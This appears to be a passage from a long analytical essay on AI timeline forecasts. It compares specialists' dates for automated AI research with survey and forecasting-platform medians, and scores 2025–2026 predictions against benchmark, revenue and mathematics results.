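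In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin gives a fuller version, citing the writer Tom Reed. Reed argues that for most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will become available only when companies use AI throughout the economy. A model can practise programming a million times overnight in a data center, but it can't practise running a hospital or negotiating a merger that way, and the results of such work may take years to appear.

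Kokotajlo answers that a superhuman researcher would remove the limitation. Today's models need far more examples than people do, but he expects this and similar weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up dramatically. AIs would then learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Christiano also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still outcompete people.

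This answer is reasonable as far as learning speed goes. People become experts without practising anything a million times, so better learning methods must be possible. But even the fastest learner needs some experience of the job, and human experts usually take years to get theirs because real-world outcomes are slow to arrive. The AI might shorten the wait by sharing what thousands of copies learn in parallel, but nobody has shown by how much.

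ronbodkin tried to put numbers on the disagreement by splitting research taste into two skills. One is judging whether an improvement found in a small experiment will still work at full scale. AI can train for this, because the company eventually runs the large version and sees the result. The other is judging whether a better score means that the model is actually more useful, which is hard to measure and easy to fool.

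ronbodkin's variant keeps the AI Futures model's rate of improvement, three standard deviations a year, for the first skill but cuts it to half a standard deviation for the second. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. With three standard deviations for both skills, the same variant gives June 2027, close to the July 2027 that ronbodkin reports as the AI Futures median.

One setting therefore moves the date by 20 months, and its value, half a standard deviation, is an assumption that nobody has measured. The variant is useful mainly for showing that automated research could arrive soon despite a serious bottleneck in hard-to-check judgement. It also shows that such a bottleneck doesn't by itself lead to dates as late as 2040, if the AI Futures model's other assumptions hold.

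A similar dispute took place in public after Patel's essay. Cindy Wu wrote on X that before anyone can improve a score, somebody must define one that captures what they want and that a model can't cheat. She considered this most of the work of building AGI and said Patel had skipped it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it can solve.

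He also described a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mostly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so an AI that is good only at machine learning might be able to do both too.

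This weakens the claim that progress needs experts from every profession. But the study covers pretraining, where a model learns from text that people have already written and predicting unseen text is a natural measure of success. The bottleneck Reed describes concerns skills that people never wrote down. Patel conceded that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. He made the same observation in 2025, but he has changed his mind about how long it will remain true once AI can improve AI.

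### Erdil's doubts about a feedback loop without more chips

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has one of the latest dates for transformative AI among people who follow these arguments closely. In the November discussion with Kokotajlo, he said he mainly doubted the software-only singularity. That would require AIs to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much more efficiently that, for example, ten years of progress took six months. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years. Patel summarized Erdil's figure as about 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo's figure was above 50%.

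METR's report does little to resolve Erdil's doubt. Anthropic's supply of chips grew quickly throughout the period METR studied, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the increase went to experiments. The report is strong evidence that AI can speed up research at a company that keeps buying more chips. It is much weaker evidence on whether the speedup would continue if the supply stopped growing, or whether research could speed up tenfold while the supply grew at its usual rate.

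Erdil still expects AI to improve, and two of his predictions will be easy to check. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

His median of 2040 is consistent with a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 if full automation would soon follow an explosion. In that case, he puts about a 20% chance on full automation in the next two years and another 30% on the 11 or 12 years after that. The yearly chance is higher at first because an explosion would probably start around the time AI takes over AI research. If none starts then, full automation has to wait for chips, data and robots, which accumulate more slowly.

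Erdil's date also seems to have moved earlier, perhaps by about five years, though it is still much later than Kokotajlo's. His previous median was 2045 for automating all remote work, which is if anything easier than full automation. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities mattered less than it seemed, since even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within two years calls for a serious plan.

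### Work that is hard to check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published on the same day as the AI Futures update, sets out another case for expecting slower change. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They also argue that the effects of AI will depend less on what it can do than on how fast people and organizations change.

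The claim about a chasm matters for the TED-AI forecasts because most of the evidence for early dates comes from tasks on the easy side of it. Anthropic's index consists of well-specified tasks, Patel's argument rests on mathematics, and METR's time horizons come from tasks that software can score. If AI is improving much more slowly at other tasks, this evidence makes TED-AI look closer than it is.

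The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced in October 2025, offers a partial test. It measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Deciding this takes judgement, so a company can't turn it into an automatic training reward as easily as it can a set of software tests.

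The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5% on freelance work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only where a computer can check the answer. If AI's freelance work is falling further behind its mathematics and coding, it is because AI has improved even faster at those.

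Percentages like these tend to rise along an S-curve, so it helps to look at the odds of success, which rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase in a little over a year. At that rate, the best agent would reach 90% around the end of August 2027. But two results a year apart are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones agents can already do.

Even a score of 90% on the index would fall short of TED-AI, because the index compares agents with ordinary professionals, while TED-AI has to match the top experts in virtually every field. The best agent scores 41.3%, so it still fails to match the professional on almost six projects in ten, in the same season that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Kapoor and his co-authors describe a gap this wide between mathematics and paid everyday work.

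Freelance projects are also only moderately open-ended. The client has already decided what to make and written it down, so the projects leave out much of what a manager or a research leader does. An agent could do very well on the index and still be poor at choosing research directions, the skill that separates an Automated Coder from an SAR. METR's small tests of evaluation design are more relevant to that skill.

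The index has even less to do with the argument about organizations. A company that could hand 41% of its freelance projects to AI would first have to identify those projects, and then check the results. This extra work could keep economic change slow, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect, even if the AI Futures Project is right about SAR in 2027, because the most important early customers for an automated researcher are the AI companies, which have already reorganized their work around AI.

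## Repeated surveys and public forecasting platforms

Most of the dates discussed so far come from a small circle of people who follow AI closely and read one another's work. Surveys and forecasting websites collect dates from larger and more varied groups, whose medians are often decades later. They can help show whether timelines lengthened in 2025, but only where a group answered the same question more than once, because a new question or a new definition of an old milestone can move a median a long way even if nobody has changed their mind.

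Few questions about dates pass this test. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has had a question about AGI open since 2020. Their medians have moved as follows:

| Who answered | What has to happen | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2061 |
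| | | 2022 | about 2060 |
| | | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2022 | 2164 |
| | | 2023 | 2116 |
| Forecasters on the website | An AI system passes four tests of general ability | 2020 | about 2070 |
| | | early 2025 | 2031 |
| | | February 2026 | 2033 |

The last row is the only one in which a date moved later, and the only one with answers from both the start and the end of 2025.

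### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should be the best source on this question because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Phil Tetlock, started the panel in the summer of 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the panel's aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI and why.

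According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel includes leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. Members of the public answer as a separate group. The institute looks for experts with high standing in their fields, so the experts are not a random sample of people who work on AI.

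LEAP surveys its panel about once a month, but the subject changes, so the panel does not give a new AGI date each time. One wave covered data centers, company valuations and the hiring of junior staff, and others covered robotics and security.

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, did ask for an AGI date. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported only one comparison with an earlier wave, on how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Despite its title, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) therefore doesn't show whether the panel changed its AGI dates.

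That question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. These are the mean levels that people who took part both times expected AI to reach:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
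| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times had come to expect more from AI by 2040. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

This is indirect evidence that timelines shortened. Both surveys asked about 2040, so the second left AI nine fewer months to reach any given level, and a panel with no new information should have lowered its answers slightly. But the panel may have expected a larger effect by 2040 because of faster adoption of roughly the same AI. The results also can't show whether the panel became more pessimistic between the surveys, because the first came before the gloom of autumn 2025 and the second came after coding agents had improved.

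### The panel's dates for AGI

For its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute described a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

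The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%). Their overall forecast would reach 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between its figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). The overall median is therefore about 2057.

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, yet experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first comes from medians and the second from averages. Still, they suggest that many panelists either expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI or didn't check one answer against the other.

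LEAP had not asked its panel this question before, and the institute does not appear to have published any more AGI dates since, so the results are a baseline for measuring change.

### The 23% that was not a probability

The first wave of LEAP described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

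The experts had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, rather than giving that probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

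The vote share an expert predicts can be far from the probability they give the rapid scenario. Suppose an expert gives spectacular progress a 10% chance and expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens. If it doesn't, the expert still expects 15% to choose it, because people will disagree about what counts. The average predicted vote is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, so the expert would answer "about 23%", more than double the 10% chance they give spectacular progress. The vote share equals the probability only if the expert expects panelists to be unanimous and reports the average over all outcomes.

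Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended calling the results probabilities. The institute can check a prediction about a vote, so it can reward accurate forecasters even when the scenarios are vague. Murphy agreed to add that respondents were choosing the best match. Bouchard credits titotal, the physicist who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, with convincing the institute that the larger point was also an error. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the launch post, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

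Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stagnate would still have to choose it, and seeing it labelled "slow" might raise everyone's idea of normal progress. Murphy replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

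The correction doesn't change the 2050 date, because the institute asked for a probability directly in 2026. But the event being forecast is still a vote among panelists. If some of them thought in 2025 that AI had already passed a level that others placed years away, the majority might not recognise AGI until well after it met the definition.

### Published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they have thought about timelines. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier surveys, so together they form the longest series of comparable answers from AI researchers.

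The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". It also told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

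The median forecast moved only a year or two earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059 or 2060. (AI Impacts first reported 2059, but its later comparison with 2023 implies 2060.) The expected wait, however, fell from 45 years to 37. The median then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

Some of that change may come from surveying different people, since AI Impacts drew its 2023 sample from six conferences and journals, up from two the year before. But the date for automating every occupation moved even further, by 48 years, and researchers also expected most of the specific tasks on the survey's list sooner. The change in the sample is unlikely to explain all of these shifts.

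The single date also depends on many choices about how to combine the answers. Each researcher gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts fit a curve to each person's points and then merge thousands of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. The choice of curve probably matters most for very late dates such as 2116, for which there is little other evidence.

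In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still presented the 2047 median as the result of the latest large expert survey. It cited a 2025 publication, but researchers had answered the survey in October 2023, before the first reasoning models.

AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and released the results in September 2026. The headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts moved earlier again. But the series has no responses from after 2024, so it can't show whether AI researchers joined the move to later dates in 2025.

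### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The gap between the 2023 medians for tasks and occupations is 69 years, down from about 104 years in 2022. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results on LessWrong, notes that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations. The dates therefore show that similar groups gave very different answers to two questions that sound almost equivalent, not that any individual researcher gave contradictory answers.

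*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the later date is for economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording gives little support for this, since AI Impacts asked when occupations would become fully *automatable*, which could happen without any company replacing a worker.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed expert forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and considered two other explanations. Researchers may have imagined that people would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines were better at every task, or they may not have thought carefully about the question. Murphy, defending LEAP, also thought it reasonable to argue that a job is more than its tasks.

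Another answer in the same survey makes it more plausible that respondents were thinking carelessly. The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2043. Yet the combined HLMI forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be better at every task by 2047, which must include AI research. Perhaps respondents pictured their own working day, with all its complications, when asked about "the job of an AI researcher", but found "every task" too abstract to picture that way.

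The wording matters less for the direction of change. Researchers in 2023 gave much earlier dates than researchers in 2022, whichever question they got. This is a good reason to trust repeated answers to one question more than the date in any single answer.

### Metaculus and the rise during 2025

In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. By early 2025 the median was 2031, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 the median was 2033 and the 25% date was 2029, both two years later than about a year before. A copy of the Metaculus page from early 2026 gives a median of August 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters, so the median may have moved by closer to a year and a half.

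The passing of time explains only part of this. Early in 2025, forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the four years between 2027 and 2031, or about six percentage points a year. If they had also given 2025 six points, the median would have moved about half a year later when that year ended without AGI. Something else must explain the remaining year or more. The expected wait also grew, from about six years to seven.

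Metaculus therefore has the clearest record of a large group lengthening its timelines in 2025. The change was similar in size to Kokotajlo's, whose median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April and January. The two changes are probably not independent, since people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are likely to read the AI Futures Project and METR. The Metaculus readings end before most of the results that led specialists to shorten their timelines in 2026, so they don't show whether the Metaculus crowd did too.

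The question has serious flaws. To count as AGI, a system has to meet four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours calls this too strict, because robotics lags behind other areas and an AI could do remote office work or help with science without robotic abilities. The conditions are too easy in other ways, because none of them tests whether an AI can pursue a long project or have a new scientific insight. A system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

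A forecaster might therefore move their date because of news about robots, while their expectations for automated AI research stayed the same. The median could also move because the participants change, since people can join or leave whenever they like. 80,000 Hours thinks the forecasters are unusually interested in AI. If the most excited ones made their forecasts in 2023 and more cautious people arrived in 2025, the median date could move later without anyone revising a forecast. LEAP avoids this problem by comparing each person's forecasts with their own earlier ones.

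### Definitions explain only part of the gap with specialists

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, more than 20 years before the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Part of that difference comes from the milestone, because an AI that can do AI research may still be worse than people at other work. Forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI from the same spring are a fairer comparison with LEAP. Kokotajlo's median was around mid-2029 and Lifland's was around mid-2033.

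That comparison makes the gap harder to explain. LEAP's milestone, beating a 90th-percentile professional, is easier than matching the top experts in virtually every field, so it should come first, but its date is 17 to 21 years later. LEAP's limit on cost and its requirement that most panelists agree might account for a few of those years. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition is close to TED-AI, so it wouldn't explain the gap either.

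Definitions matter more for the AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus than for the AI Futures forecasts, which don't require AI to do physical work. "Every task" in the HLMI definition includes physical work, so a researcher who expects robots to take decades has to give a late HLMI date even if they expect AI to do all office work soon.

### Who answers

80,000 Hours collected forecasts from three groups that used the same Metaculus definition, so differences between them must have other causes:

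| Group | When | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters in a general tournament | 2022 | about 2048 |
| Samotsvety, superforecasters with a strong interest in AI | 2023 | about 2029 |
| Forecasters on the website | early 2025 | 2027 |
| | February 2026 | 2029 |

Members of the first two groups have excellent forecasting records, but the groups' dates are almost 20 years apart. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's dates were considerably later in 2022, so timing accounts for some of the difference. The rest probably comes from who belongs to each group. Lifland is one of Samotsvety's leaders, so its forecast isn't independent support for the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

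People who fill in an open survey about AI for fun are also likely to already expect a lot from it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an open survey on AI progress in 2025, in which the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

Researchers' views also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies, though 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The two groups therefore disagreed more about what would follow automation than about whether it was worth worrying about.

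In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found a much larger divide between Anthropic's staff and the American public. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Anthropic's staff may be better informed, because they see unreleased models and get more out of AI. Of those surveyed, 59% said AI cut the time they needed for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. But people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and its employees gain financially if they are right. The survey can't show how much of their view comes from what they learned there rather than what they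 already believed.

### How much thought goes into a date

Kokotajlo and Lifland have spent years on their forecasts, while a LEAP panelist gets questions on many subjects and may have only a few minutes for each. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his forecasts there "formal (if rushed)" (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

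Answers to two of LEAP's questions about METR's chart suggest that the experts did not work out what their forecasts implied. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert gave 2030 as the year when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

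The horizon would take until 2030 to grow from 3.4 hours to eight only if it doubled once every two and a half to three years. The second question is somewhat harder because it includes tasks much longer than eight hours, but that hardly explains such a sudden slowdown. Superforecasters gave 2028, which fits their short-term forecast better. Some experts may have had reasons to expect progress to stall after 2026, but it seems at least as likely that they answered each question separately and that their AGI dates contain similar inconsistencies.

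Some people who follow AI closely have long timelines. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate on that year's questions as people who expected it sooner. Erdil knows the evidence well and has a median of 2040. Such forecasters agree with those who have shorter timelines about next year's benchmark scores, but disagree about how much that progress will change the world outside the tests.

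### How quickly a group revises

Specialists can publish a new date within days of a result, but a survey takes months to run and sometimes years to appear. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after asking the questions. Todd points out that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in the month the survey was published.

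Groups can also be slow to change their minds, though AI researchers moved their forecast by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Everyone could try ChatGPT, but METR's report on Anthropic is a technical document with most of the important evidence redacted, so it will probably take longer to affect people who don't follow the subject.

LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates six months before that report, so comparing them with the specialists' November forecasts slightly exaggerates the disagreement. Lifland moved his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier by at least two years between August and November. A shift of the same size would still leave the LEAP median in the late 2040s.

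## Forecasts of 2024 and 2025 scored against what happened

Many of the people who forecast when transformative AI will arrive have also predicted benchmark scores, revenue and similar quantities a year or two ahead. It is too early to score a forecast of AGI in 2050 or of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but enough of the short-term predictions can now be checked to show which way forecasters tend to err.

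In October 2026 Todd scored a batch of these forecasts, including his own, and concluded that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than almost everyone expected. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress.

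### Predictions for the end of 2026

Most of these forecasts come from LEAP panelists, including Todd. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming-contest problems.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
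| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most panelists: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panelists: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He did not expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030, but it came close more than three years early. His other three formal forecasts were within his stated intervals, although his median for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

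On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of three hours six minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, which was 3 hours according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasts from experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours) left almost no room for progress in the remaining seven months.

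Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. On average, though, the world has moved more slowly than in the scenario.

### A survey that was close on benchmarks

Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Epoch AI analyzed an open survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025:

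| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
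| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. These forecasters expected FrontierMath to reach 40% a year before Todd expected it to reach 32%.

OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was still open, so some forecasters knew the result when they answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares the answers given before and after the announcement. The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. The 40% forecast was therefore accurate in large part because it included people who answered after seeing the jump.

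The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew much faster than expected. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But the outdated figure doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. People who follow AI closely also expected the public to become worried about it much sooner than it did.

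An older analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a similar bias on benchmarks. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. Forecasters have therefore been underestimating benchmark progress for some time, but they seem to have started underestimating revenue only recently.

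### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 forecasters, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours in case the faster recent trend was real.

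Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so the horizon had to double only once more in the next ten months to reach her median. She did not take the figure literally, because it was so uncertain, but she was impressed that agents had written a browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new system, work that would take people weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

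METR could not do so with its old tasks, but it published results from a harder set in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the January median was too low and the result is close to the top of Cotra's range. Her March guess was about right on the growth rate, since going from 12 hours to 100 by December requires doubling every three and a half months. We still don't know whether any model has reached 100 hours, and the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

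Cotra had also chosen ten tasks in January that a reader can picture more easily. She gave each of five an 80% chance of falling to AI by the end of 2026, and each of five harder ones a 20% chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she scored them as of 13 August, with help from two AI models:

| Area | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
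| Organizing | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Film | A coherent four-minute video: close | A festival-quality short film: not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | An excellent ten-hour text game or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

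The last entry is ambiguous because AI had proved new results, but people doubted it could explain them well enough to write the paper unaided.

Her probabilities imply that AI should complete five of the ten tasks by December. At an even rate, it would have completed three by mid-August, and she counted roughly four. That agrees with her estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. However, ten tasks are too few to measure a rate well, and the faster progress was mostly in mathematics. Progress on organizing events was about on schedule.

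### Averaging two trends

Todd blames his low forecasts on two errors. The first was how he handled an apparent change in trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and he also gave too little weight to the chance that it would speed up again.

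Cotra's January forecast shows how much the doubling time matters. A time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 48 hours if it doubled every four. The two projections differ by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and almost six after two.

Choosing a median between two possible trends is reasonable for someone who can't tell which is right. The larger problem is that Cotra's range was too narrow. She gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, so a continuation of the recent trend was outside the range she considered likely. A forecaster who thought the two trends equally plausible would have needed a range that comfortably included both 18 and 48 hours.

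People often give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% confidence intervals on AI's progress by 2027, including how it would rank in a programming contest. Although they could have answered "0 to 100", they gave such narrow ranges on the contest question that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. The other questions showed the same overconfidence.

### Misreading scores near zero

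Todd's second error was to measure benchmark progress in percentage points. He explains that on the curve benchmarks usually follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equal to going from 10% to 12%. In percentage points, a rise from 2% to 4% looks like almost no progress, even though the odds of solving a problem have doubled.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line gives a score just under 70% by September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:49 to 2:3, which is five doublings in a year, and nine more months at that rate gives odds of about 9:1, or a score of 90%. The actual score was 94%. The forecast based on odds was closer, though partly by luck, because o3 supplied much of the first year's rise in one jump.

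Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

### Mathematics, the largest miss

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054, 29 years away, for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. In November, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by the news site Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities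 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Specialists missed this too. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he had not expected AI to beat FrontierMath so quickly. He had also thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

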